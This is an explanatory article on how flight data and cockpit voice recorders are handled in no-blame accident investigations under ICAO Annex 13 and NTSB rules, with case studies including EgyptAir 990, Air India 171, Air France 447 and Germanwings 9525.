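# Flight recorders in no-blame accident investigation under ICAO Annex 13 and the NTSB

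## How accident investigation is kept apart from blame

A flight recorder, popularly called a "black box", is a crash-protected device that stores data or sound from a flight. Airliners carry two. The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measured values such as altitude, airspeed, heading, engine power and the pilots' control inputs. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores the pilots' speech and radio calls, as well as sounds such as alarms, the click of a switch or a knock on the cockpit door. With both, an investigator can match what the aircraft did to what the crew said and heard, second by second, but neither recorder stores anyone's reasons for acting.

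After a crash, two kinds of inquiry usually want those recordings. A safety investigation, also called a no-blame investigation, looks for the causes of the accident to prevent another. A judicial investigation, by prosecutors or courts, looks for the people or companies criminally or civilly liable for it. The rules that separate the two are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, maintains these rules because people who fear that their words will be used in court may stop talking to investigators, which would make the next accident harder to explain.

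### Cause without fault

Paragraph 3.1 of the current text, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and adds that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The rules supporting this principle came decades after ICAO adopted the first edition in 1951. ICAO added a provision on separating investigations from judicial proceedings in 1994, and has required every country to set up an independent investigation authority only since 2016.

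Investigators cannot assign blame but must still explain why the aircraft crashed. ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and adds that identifying them "does not imply the assignment of fault".

A pilot who has just landed might reach for the flap lever but pull the landing gear lever beside it, dropping the aircraft onto its belly. The investigator can state as a cause that the pilot moved the wrong lever, and the FDR data will show it, but the investigator also looks for what made the mistake more likely. In this example, the two levers had the same shape, the pilot had trained on a type with their positions reversed, and the airline knew of two earlier slips but had warned nobody. Without any one of these, the accident would have been less likely, which is roughly what ICAO means by a "contributing factor".

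A finding of fault also requires a duty, a standard of conduct that somebody fell short of, and a legal consequence. The statement about the lever would be true whether a court decided that the pilot was careless or that any competent pilot could have made the same slip and the manufacturer should pay.

Pilots of American bombers in the Second World War repeatedly confused the landing gear and flap levers. Punishing them would have left the levers as they were. Changing the knobs solved the problem, and on airliners today the gear lever ends in a small wheel and the flap lever in a wing shape.

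### Who investigates

Suppose a Spanish airline leases a Brazilian-built jet from an Irish company and keeps it on the Irish register, and the jet crashes in Morocco. Morocco is the State of Occurrence, so it must open and run the investigation, though it may delegate all or part of it to another country or a regional body. Ireland (the State of Registry), Spain (the State of the Operator) and Brazil (the State of Design and of Manufacture) may each appoint an accredited representative. The representatives bring advisers, including people the airline and the manufacturer propose. They can examine the wreckage, take part in the readout of the recorders, and join the deliberations on causes.

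Countries that lost citizens have a smaller role. They get an expert who may visit the site, see the facts that the lead country has cleared for release, and receive the final report. If the aircraft comes down outside any country's territory, the State of Registry leads the investigation, which is why France investigated Air France 447 after it fell into the Atlantic. ICAO does not normally take part unless the responsible country asks for help, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

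These rules require the investigating authority to be independent of the country's aviation authorities, because the regulator approved the aircraft and licensed the pilot, and its decisions may be among the causes. The investigating authority must also control its own work, including how far to take an inquiry. Under paragraph 5.4.1, the investigation must be separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability. ICAO suggests assigning the two processes to different experts, who still have to coordinate because they need the same wreckage and recorders.

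These rules bind governments only partly, because a country that cannot or will not follow an ICAO Standard may notify ICAO of the difference and follow its own practice instead.

### The American model

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents. It is not part of the Department of Transportation or of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024) explains that the members vote on the "probable cause", the Board's formal statement of why an accident happened.

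The Board cannot fine an airline for unsafe flying, ground a fleet or write a safety rule. It issues safety recommendations to those who can act, and the recipients may decline them. When the Board revised its procedures, the American Trucking Associations asked it to attach a cost-benefit analysis to each recommendation, arguing that regulators cannot adopt standards that fail such a test and that unadopted recommendations pile up. The Board refused in NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017). It argued that these analyses would require specialist staff and delay urgent recommendations, and that they should be left to the regulator that works out the specific rule.

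Federal regulations (49 CFR 831.4) describe the Board's investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", meaning there is no plaintiff or defendant. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*, a trade body's summary for its members, adds that under the same rule the proceedings are not held to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

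Congress backed this up with a rule of evidence in section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which bars the use of any part of a Board report on an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. The section does not mention criminal trials. It also does not cover the factual reports that individual investigators write, which the Board's regulations treat as separate documents and allow into court. A jury in the landing-gear case could therefore read that the gear lever was up and that the two levers were alike, but not what the Board concluded from those facts.

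### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents each year and another 500 in other kinds of transport. It manages this workload by borrowing experts, many of them from the companies whose products or staff were involved.

After a major accident, an NTSB team travels from Washington, and the investigator-in-charge names the parties to the investigation at the first meeting on site. Under the regulation published on FindLaw, only the FAA has a right to be a party. The Board usually chooses the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the unions, for their expertise. Every company representative then signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, promising to withhold nothing relevant from the Board and certifying that they are not taking part to prepare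 for litigation. Lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers may not serve as party representatives.

The investigator-in-charge sorts the representatives into groups by subject, such as engines, structures or air traffic control, each under an NTSB chairman. The recorder groups work at headquarters in Washington, and their members sign additional agreements about the recordings. Each group compiles field notes, which every member signs before leaving. A member who disputes a passage is still expected to sign, and to mark the objection. The chairman writes a factual report from the notes and shows the draft to the group for comment, but does not need its agreement. The factual reports go into a public docket.

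From that point, NTSB staff do the analysis without the companies. A party may submit proposed findings of cause and recommendations, which the Board also puts in the docket. The five Board members then deliberate at a public meeting where no outsider may address them. Under Annex 13, an accredited representative joins the deliberations on causes, with advisers whom the manufacturer may have proposed, so a company can be closer to the analysis in a foreign investigation than in an American one.

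The complaint about this arrangement is that companies that may soon be defendants help record the facts, while the people who may sue them are excluded. Lawline's *Who Gets to Talk*, a course for lawyers on whether plaintiffs should have party status, points out that the Board does not admit victims and their families, though they have perhaps the greatest interest in knowing what went wrong.

The NTSB answers that it invites parties because they have knowledge it lacks, and that no other process works as well for major accidents. An engineer who designed a valve can explain in an hour what an outsider would need weeks to work out. A manufacturer that learns of a defect from the inquiry can also start fixing it before the final report. The Board keeps control throughout, since it can expel a party that withholds information or disobeys instructions.

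These safeguards protect well against a company dictating the conclusion, but less well against it influencing what enters the record. A chairman can overrule an engineer's comment, but will find it much harder to notice that the engineer never suggested a particular test. The manufacturer also gets information earlier than the families, because its staff were in the hangar while the families have to wait for the docket. Limits on sharing factual information inside a party's organisation normally end once the fact-finding is over, and the certification allows for the possibility that such information will eventually appear in litigation.

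### The trouble with "probable cause"

Another objection is that the Board's statement of probable cause, its most quoted sentence, can read like a verdict, whatever disclaimer follows it. Americans know "probable cause" as what the police need before they make an arrest. Even without that association, a short formal statement of cause, such as "The pilot selected the wrong lever", draws attention to the last thing that went wrong, which is very often something a pilot did.

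The Board has little choice about the phrase, because federal law requires it to establish the "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. It can defend the practice on the grounds that it may name more than one probable cause and that it regards safety recommendations, not the statement of cause, as the most important product of an investigation. Those recommendations may address weaknesses that had no direct part in the accident. In the example, the Board could name the pilot's action as a probable cause and still address its main recommendation to the manufacturer of the levers.

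That defence works well inside the system but less well outside it. Section 1154(b) bars the use of the sentence in a damages suit, but newspapers can still print it in a headline. If the statement mentions the slip without the identical levers, readers will tend to look to the pilot rather than the design. Other countries can avoid the problem because Annex 13 allows an investigation to determine causes, contributing factors or both.

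### When a crime is suspected

The separation is hardest to maintain when someone may have brought the aircraft down on purpose. NTSB investigations normally have priority over those of other federal agencies. Under section 1131 of Title 49, the Board must give up that priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, in consultation with the Board's chairman, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident and notifies the Board. The Board keeps its authority to continue investigating. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the FBI led the investigation and NTSB specialists helped with the recorders.

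Annex 13 similarly requires an investigator-in-charge who suspects "unlawful interference", ICAO's term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage, to make sure immediately that the aviation security authorities know. This duty does not require the investigator to stop. France, for example, ran safety and criminal investigations in parallel after the 2015 Germanwings crash.

ICAO announced on 27 March 2026 that its Council had amended Annex 13 because some safety investigations had stopped and others had passed entirely to other organisations, so that reports were late or never appeared. ICAO did not name the accidents. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists suspected hostile acts among the recurring reasons for missing reports, though it considers parallel criminal or judicial proceedings the most common source of delay. It notes that some countries treat a criminal inquiry as overriding their duties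 under the annex.

ICAO presented the change, Amendment 20, as new global standards that will ensure investigations are not halted or compromised. But two months earlier, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) described a draft in which the statement that countries must finish a safety investigation even where unlawful interference is involved was only a Note. Under ICAO's drafting rules, Notes are not part of the Standards, though a Note can still make it harder for a government to claim that it misread its obligations.

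The draft also covered cases in which the country leading the investigation is itself linked to the attack. Such a country could hand the inquiry to another state or a regional organisation, or invite ICAO to observe. These steps were voluntary, so a government with something to hide could decline them all. The draft listed them in an attachment of guidance, and ICAO's announcement likewise describes them as measures that states "may take".

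Paragraph 5.4.3, a Standard in Annex 13, currently gives investigators unrestricted access to all "available" evidential material. The European Commission reported that "available" could act as a condition on that access, particularly when officials held sensitive data, and the draft amendment deleted the word. ICAO has confirmed that the adopted amendment clarifies investigators' right to all evidential material without delay. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028, and "available" stays in the Standard until then.

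## From recovered recorder to published report

Even with full access to a recorder, investigators may find that the event they are studying is no longer on it. Manufacturers build recorders to survive fire, impact and deep water, but a cockpit voice recorder keeps only a fixed length of sound and records over the oldest part for as long as it has power. A bad crash usually cuts the power. An aircraft that lands safely after a serious incident still has power, so the recorder may keep running at the gate and record over the incident.

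### Stopping the recorder

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely. Nobody cut power to the CVR in time, so its two-hour memory overwrote the event. The flight data survived because FDRs already kept 25 hours, but the NTSB lost the sound that would have helped explain the crew's trouble communicating.

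The NTSB's investigator-in-charge is supposed to have someone pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible, but usually only the airline's staff are near enough to do it. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that, after an NTSB recommendation, the FAA issued a safety alert advising airlines to have crews or mechanics cut the power and to put the procedure in their manuals. The alert isn't binding, and it works only if someone remembers the circuit breaker after a frightening event.

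A longer recording is a better safeguard against overwriting. The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada jet lined up with a San Francisco taxiway and flew low over waiting airliners. The airline learned how serious the event was only after the CVR had overwritten the recording. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more that the NTSB has investigated since. Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021.

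The American rule took effect on 2 February 2026. It covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, the date Congress had set. It extends to heavy aircraft with fewer than 30 seats in 2027, and in 2029 to lighter aircraft that must carry a CVR. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026), issued in May, fixed typographical and formatting errors.

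The rule does not cover existing aircraft, but Congress has separately ordered airlines to retrofit theirs by May 2030. The FAA estimated that the new recorders would add at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft, but that equipping the whole existing fleet would cost about $582 million. The NTSB objected that the FAA had overcounted the fleet. Until 2030, an older airliner can legally fly with a recorder that would overwrite the audio of an event like Alaska 1282, as happened on that flight.

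### Custody and readout

In an American investigation, nobody may open or play the voice recorder at the crash site or on the airline's premises. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) tells staff to send it to the Board's laboratory in Washington, if necessary on a commercial flight, with a colleague there to meet it on arrival. A recorder found in water has to stay in water, preferably fresh, because it may corrode as it dries. The handbook suggests packing it in a sealed plastic drinks container.

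A specialist copies the entire recording, without filters, before anyone listens to it. The directors of two NTSB offices, or their deputies, then listen to it with the specialist. They consult the investigator-in-charge and decide how much to transcribe and whether a summary would be enough. They can give urgent information to the team in the field by telephone, but may not play the recording over the phone.

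When another country leads the investigation, its investigator-in-charge makes these decisions. Many countries have no suitable laboratory and ask the NTSB or its French counterpart, the BEA, for help. The NTSB then tries to follow the other country's procedures, returns the original and keeps no copy of the voice recording.

The flight data recorder presents a different problem, since it holds long runs of binary numbers in a fixed order. Engineers need a document for that particular aircraft, or group of aircraft, to know which position holds which measurement. For many measurements the conversion is then a straight line:

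physical value = offset + (scale × stored number)

If the offset is zero and the scale is 0.25 knots, a stored value of 1,000 means an airspeed of 250 knots. An engineer who uses the wrong document for this conversion can get a smooth, believable curve that is false. Laboratories therefore check the result against known information, such as the height of the runway before take-off or a routine earlier flight on the same recorder.

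The recorder samples some parameters several times a second and others only once every few seconds. If it samples a warning light once a second, and the light comes on within the same second as a control movement, the data may not show which came first.

Investigators then synchronize the voice and data recordings. They usually match them using the pilots' radio calls, because the FDR records when the transmit button is pressed and the CVR records the words. If one call appears 4,000 seconds into the data and 6,100 seconds into the sound, subtracting 2,100 seconds from every CVR time aligns the two. A later call shows whether one clock is running fast. Air traffic control's recordings supply the time of day. At the NTSB, a recorder specialist normally does this work alone.

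### Transcribing the voices

A small group chaired by the specialist writes the transcript. The NTSB must invite the FAA, and typically invites the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, which may usually send one person each. At least one member should be a pilot qualified on the aircraft, and usually at least one knows the crew's voices. Surviving crew members may not join the group. The Board may let them listen to the recording later as a courtesy and can note their comments in the factual report, but it does not change the transcript.

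The members listen to the recording once without stopping, then go back and write down the words and sounds. They must not interpret what they hear. If a click could have come from several switches, the transcript should not name one. Even a distinctive noise is described only as a "sound similar to" its likely source. A separate study of the sound's frequencies can sometimes determine engine speed.

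The chairman destroys members' notes at the end of the meeting, and members are not allowed to repeat what they heard. The two directors can later cut swearing and conversation they consider irrelevant, marking each cut. They also decide whether the transcript records a disagreement over what a sound was. Outsiders therefore see a transcript that the Board has edited and have no audio to check it against.

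Investigators can check the recordings against the wreckage and radar. After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, investigators found the thrust levers near idle in the burnt cockpit. The recorder showed that they had been forward, at take-off thrust, until impact. Without the recorder data, an investigator might have concluded that the pilots had pulled the power back.

### EgyptAir 990

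Investigators can disagree even when the recorders have been handled carefully. EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people aboard. Egypt, where the aircraft was registered, had the right to lead the investigation but delegated it to the NTSB.

Both recorders survived. After the captain left the cockpit, the relief first officer, alone at the controls, said quietly in Arabic, "I rely on God." The autopilot disconnected, and he repeated the phrase several times as the engines went to idle and the nose dropped. The captain came back and asked what was happening. During the dive, the two elevators moved in opposite directions. These surfaces on the tail pitch the nose up or down and normally move together. The recorders stopped after the engines shut down, and only radar shows that the aircraft climbed again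 before its final descent.

The NTSB took the split elevators to mean that the captain was pulling back while the relief first officer pushed forward. It examined possible failures in the elevator system and found none that matched the recorded movements. In 2002 it named the relief first officer's control inputs as the probable cause and said the reason for them "was not determined".

Egypt's civil aviation authority concluded that he had not dived the aircraft deliberately. It considered a mechanical fault in the right elevator's controls a plausible cause, citing damage to the recovered parts, and said the NTSB had not properly investigated that possibility. Egyptians also objected to treating the repeated phrase as sinister, because devout Muslims use it at the start of ordinary tasks.

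The NTSB had the better case. The data show the throttles moving to idle about a second before the elevators pushed the nose down, and a fault in the elevators would not have moved the throttles. This argument depends on the flight data and the aligned clocks, because the words recorded in the cockpit, which got most of the public attention, fit either account.

### Who may hear the recording

Paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 restricts the use of certain records outside the investigation. Cockpit voice and image recordings and their transcripts are protected from the moment of the accident, whoever holds them. Witness statements, medical details, air traffic control recordings, investigators' analysis and draft reports are protected only while the investigating authority holds or controls them. The paragraph does not list the FDR's raw values among the protected records.

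Protected records can still be disclosed if a balancing test set out in Appendix 2 of the annex favours it. Each country names one or more competent authorities, which may be courts, to apply the test. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains the procedure. The authority first identifies the public interest behind the request and sends the applicant to the original source if the same information is available there. If the record is sought for legal or disciplinary proceedings, the authority must also be satisfied that an important disputed fact cannot be settled without it. The authority then decides whether the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

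Appendix 2 lists factors to weigh, among them consent, privacy, an urgent danger to life, and signs of gross negligence or criminal intent. The manual gives public curiosity almost no weight. Paragraph 5.12.5 separately keeps cockpit audio from the public, though a final report may quote relevant parts of the transcript.

Section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code similarly forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. The Board must publish them at a public hearing or, if it holds none, when most of the other factual reports enter the public docket.

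A party to a court case can ask for the recording under section 1154(a) of the U.S. Code. The judge must first listen to it in private, and may grant access only if the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and the recording is necessary for one. The judge must then limit its use to that case and to people who need it. The court can admit the recording as evidence only under seal.

### The argument over protection

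These rules are harder to justify for a recorder than for a witness, because fear of prosecution can silence a witness, but a court's later use of a recording doesn't change what the microphone picked up.

Defenders of the rules reply that pilots know they are being recorded and may speak less freely as a result. Unions and individual pilots made this argument when the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders. The Teamsters, among others, warned that pilots would censor themselves if they expected their employer to misread their conversations. Airlines train crews to speak up because silence in a cockpit is dangerous. Others feared that investigators would find material from earlier, unrelated flights. Crews can also disable a recorder they distrust by pulling the same circuit breaker the FAA wants them to pull after an incident. Few other workers have everything they say at work recorded, and a cockpit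 recording may include the crew's last words.

The privacy argument is strong regardless of how pilots would behave. The predictions about their behaviour have less support, because the objections in the FAA's account are mostly fears rather than measured effects. The FAA answered that its rules bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. It also conceded that it cannot control what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, which was much of what worried the pilots.

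One argument for disclosing cockpit recordings is that bereaved families otherwise have to trust an edited transcript from a body they did not choose. Independent listeners might also catch a mistake, and a defendant may need a remark that the investigators considered irrelevant. A judge could meet most of these needs by listening in private, without a dying crew's voices being broadcast. The objections to private review are much weaker than those to public release, and both Annex 13 and American law allow for it.

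### Air India 171

Investigators find it hardest to keep a recording secret once they have released part of it. Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed seconds after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report 30 days later. It reported that both engines' fuel control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" just after take-off. The bureau also paraphrased one exchange from the recording, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other denied doing so, but it did not identify which pilot was which.

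Readers could suspect one of the two dead pilots but didn't have enough information to test the suspicion. Much of the speculation focused on the captain, Sumeet Sabharwal. His father and a safety charity asked India's Supreme Court to supervise an independent investigation, arguing that nobody could trust the inquiry without independent access to the voice recording.

The Federation of Indian Pilots blamed an electrical failure, citing reports of flickering cabin lights and the aircraft's history of electrical trouble (Mehta, 2026, *Pilots' body claims electric failure led to Air India Boeing crash*). In July 2026, the government said that checks at the manufacturer's level had so far found nothing abnormal in the fuel control switch (Mehta, 2026, *Air India AI-171 Crash*). A sound switch would count against one electrical explanation but would not rule out all the others.

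Later disclosures were just as incomplete. The AAIB told the court that it had prepared a transcript and carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind. The filing did not identify the person studied, according to Reuters' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026).

The bureau refuses to share the audio, citing an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving it to the public or any outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). Annex 13 supports withholding it from the public, but the balancing test would normally decide whether a committee working confidentially for a court could receive it. ICAO's manual allows a legislature to do the weighing in advance for a whole class of records, but a blanket rule cannot take account of a case in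 which a pilot's family has lost trust in the inquiry.

The government had promised the court a sealed draft of the final report in early October. On 18 November, 17 months after the crash, the final report was still unpublished. The government's lawyer said that day that the investigation was at the "fag end" and asked for another two to three weeks to follow international protocols. The court agreed, according to *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'* (Mohanty, 2026).

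### Deadlines and missing reports

Before publishing its report, the investigating State must send a draft to the other States taking part. They have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigators should append any comments they reject, so that readers can see disputes like the one over EgyptAir 990.

IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association, sets out the timetable. For an accident that attracts wide attention, the authority should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report is due within 12 months "if possible". A country that misses that date must issue a statement on each anniversary describing its progress and any safety issues. If it publishes neither, another participating country can ask to release the safety issues itself, and may do so if it gets no reply within 30 days.

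An anniversary statement can satisfy the rule with very little content. IANS's *Ahmedabad Plane Crash* (2026) reported part of India's June 2026 statement, in which the government said the inquiry was continuing and asked the public not to speculate. The United States has a firmer limit for its own files. Section 1114(f) requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation when the final report appears or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. For Air India 171, the two years end on 12 June 2027.

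Mark Searle, IATA's global director of safety, said in November 2026 that countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under the international rules, and that he saw no real improvement. China has still not published one on the 2022 China Eastern crash. In Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), Hassan Shahidi, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said that authorities usually blame a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have crashed the aircraft deliberately. Training would help with the staff shortage, but it would do little when a government already knows what its report would say and considers it too sensitive to publish.

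### After the recommendations

Recipients may decline the NTSB's recommendations, so the agency tracks and grades their replies. It calls a reply "unacceptable" if the recipient disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long.

In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the Board found that the FAA's decisions had caused the accident, including its decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from airliners. The FAA therefore had to respond to recommendations about its own failures. In September 2026 the Board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*).

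The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft are broadcasting. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had reviewed helicopter routes and issued a directive to keep helicopters and planes apart, but had not said whether it would require the equipment. Its administrator said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

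Homendy and some of the bereaved families took the case to Congress. The Senate had passed one bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under a fast-track procedure. The House then passed a rival bill by 396 votes to 10. By mid-September, neither bill had become law.

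## What the recorders settled on Air France 447 and Germanwings 9525

France's BEA read out both recorders from Air France 447 and both from Germanwings 9525. It had the Germanwings voice recorder the day after the crash. It waited almost two years for the Air France 447 recorders, and its reports from that period show how much investigators can establish from other evidence.

### Air France 447 without its recorders

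An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The crew sent no distress message, but the aircraft automatically transmitted 24 maintenance messages by satellite in its last minutes. Airlines use such messages to plan repairs.

Ten of the messages came from a disagreement between measured airspeeds just after 2:10 UTC, and eleven more could be linked to similar problems, according to the BEA's *Interim Report n°2 on the accident on 1st June 2009*, published that December. The messages also showed that the autopilot had disconnected and that the flight control computers had switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

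French and Brazilian ships collected about a thousand floating parts of Air France 447, mostly light ones. The floor of the crew rest compartment had bent upwards and its ceiling downwards, and the galleys were crushed vertically, about equally on the left and right. The BEA deduced from this damage that the aircraft was probably intact when it hit the water, with its nose up and its wings nearly level, and that it was falling fast. Oxygen mask containers that had stayed shut showed that the cabin had not lost pressure.

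Investigators therefore knew roughly how the emergency began and ended, but not what the crew did in the four minutes between. Losing airspeed readings does not normally bring down an airliner. Other Airbus crews had lost them in cruise and flown on, and Air France told pilots in its training notes to set a pitch and thrust suited to the phase of flight. Without the recorders, the BEA wrote, the causes "have still not been determined".

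Each recorder had an acoustic beacon designed to transmit for at least 30 days. Ships and a submarine listened for the beacons across about 22,000 square kilometres and heard nothing. Two sonar searches also failed. A third found the wreckage on 2 April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres and only 6.5 nautical miles from the last position the aircraft transmitted.

### The last four minutes

Air France 447's recorders reached the BEA on 12 May 2011, after 23 months in salt water. Engineers dried the memory boards in an oven and replaced broken components on the voice recorder's boards. The manufacturer's equipment then produced audio files that were too short and partly out of order, so the engineers read each memory chip separately and rebuilt the files. By 15 May they had two hours of sound and all of the about 1,300 flight parameters, as the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June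 2009* (2012) describes.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02, leaving two co-pilots at the controls, with the one in the right-hand seat flying. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure used to calculate airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

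The pilot flying took over and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague said, "we've lost the speeds", and then asked him several times to descend. He made some nose-down inputs, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Instead, the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the sidestick. About 15 seconds later all three airspeed displays agreed again, and the aircraft reached its highest point, about 38,000 feet.

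The captain returned at 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the stall was now much deeper. The air was meeting the wings at more than 40 degrees, and the computers no longer accepted the measured speeds as valid. About half a minute later the pilot flying pushed the nose down. This was the correct action, but it made the speeds valid again and so set off the stall warning. The recordings establish this sequence to within about a tenth of a second, but they cannot show whether it misled the pilot.

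Air France 447 hit the sea at 2:14:28 with its nose 16 degrees up, falling at nearly 11,000 feet per minute. The recorder data confirmed the wreckage examiners' conclusions about the impact.

### Why the crew did not recover

The flight data left little doubt about what the pilots did wrong, but the BEA decided it still needed to understand their behaviour. After the readout, it set up a group that included pilots, a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science.

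Training and the cockpit displays were both part of the explanation. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous year's training, but neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude for unreliable airspeed or for flying by hand. The crew saw a series of messages about systems that had switched off, but no clear message that the airspeeds disagreed. The BEA also examined how Air France, Airbus and the regulators had handled earlier reports of the same failure, and how the French authorities supervised the airline.

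The BEA issued 41 recommendations after the Air France 447 crash, on subjects from simulators and cockpit design to sea rescue. Yet the summary at the front of its report lists six events that led to the crash, and five of them are things the crew did or failed to do. A reader who stops there will conclude that pilot error caused the crash, as readers of an NTSB probable cause often do.

### What the recorders missed

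The most awkward gap in the data is the airspeed shown to the pilot who was flying. The FDR normally stored the speed on the left-hand display, and he was looking at the right-hand one. If the left-hand speed became invalid, the recorder stored the right-hand speed instead, without marking the change. The BEA partly reconstructed what he saw from fault messages in the memory of two other computers recovered from the seabed.

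A second gap in the recorded data concerns the flight director, which draws crossbars on each pilot's display to show which way to steer. On this flight the bars vanished and reappeared several times. The FDR stored whether they were visible but not where they pointed. This is one of the more important omissions because, if the bars indicated a climb, they may have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling back.

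The BEA recommended that recorders store the right-hand displays and the position of the crossbars. It also asked for a camera to film the instrument panel, with strict confidentiality rules for the images. The camera would record what a pilot could see, so no one would need to guess in advance which values will matter. It would also add to the surveillance pilots already object to.

Other recommendations addressed the search. The BEA wanted beacons that transmit for 90 days, and an additional beacon on a lower frequency. The existing signal did not carry far enough for ordinary equipment to detect it in water deeper than about 1,500 metres, whereas military ships and submarines can pick up lower frequencies from near the surface. The BEA also wanted aircraft to regularly send basic data such as position, altitude and speed, and to start transmitting automatically in an emergency. Such data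 could lead searchers to a wreck sooner, but the BEA needed the recorded control inputs and voices to explain this accident.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left its cruising altitude without permission and descended into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Controllers watched the descent and called repeatedly but got no answer. That evidence was consistent with a deliberate act, a hijacking, or both pilots being unconscious.

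Searchers found the voice recorder that afternoon, and the flight data recorder nine days after the crash. The BEA's *Final Report* (2016) combines data from both. At 9:30:08 UTC the captain told the co-pilot that he was leaving the cockpit. The microphones picked up the door opening at 9:30:24 and closing three seconds later. At 9:30:53 the altitude selected on the autopilot changed within one second from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting on an A320, and the aircraft began to descend.

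Over the next four minutes the co-pilot raised the target speed to the maximum in several steps. The buzzer that requests entry to the cockpit sounded at 9:34:31. The recording then contains calls from the cabin, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, from 9:39:30, what sounded like violent blows on the door. The terrain warning started 25 seconds before the impact at 9:41:06.

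The voice recorder also picked up the co-pilot's breathing during the descent. This got a great deal of attention, but on its own it shows only that he was alive. The speed changes are stronger evidence that he was conscious, because he was alone in the cockpit and somebody had to keep turning the speed knob for almost two minutes after the first adjustment.

The FDR also contained data from that morning's flight to Barcelona. While the captain was out of the cockpit on that flight, the selected altitude changed to 100 feet for three seconds and later returned to that value several times. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, so neither the controller nor the captain had much reason to notice. The earlier selections look like a rehearsal because the same setting appeared on both flights, each time with the captain away. A single instance might have been a slip.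 The NTSB had no comparable evidence in its EgyptAir 990 investigation.

### After a deliberate act

The recorders could not show why the Germanwings co-pilot crashed the aircraft. The BEA also relied on medical evidence to conclude that he had decided to kill himself. He had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and a condition on his medical certificate made it invalid if he relapsed. From December 2014 he had symptoms that could fit a psychotic depression. Two weeks before the crash, a private doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Several doctors gave him sick notes, but not all of these reached Germanwings, and no doctor told the aviation authorities.

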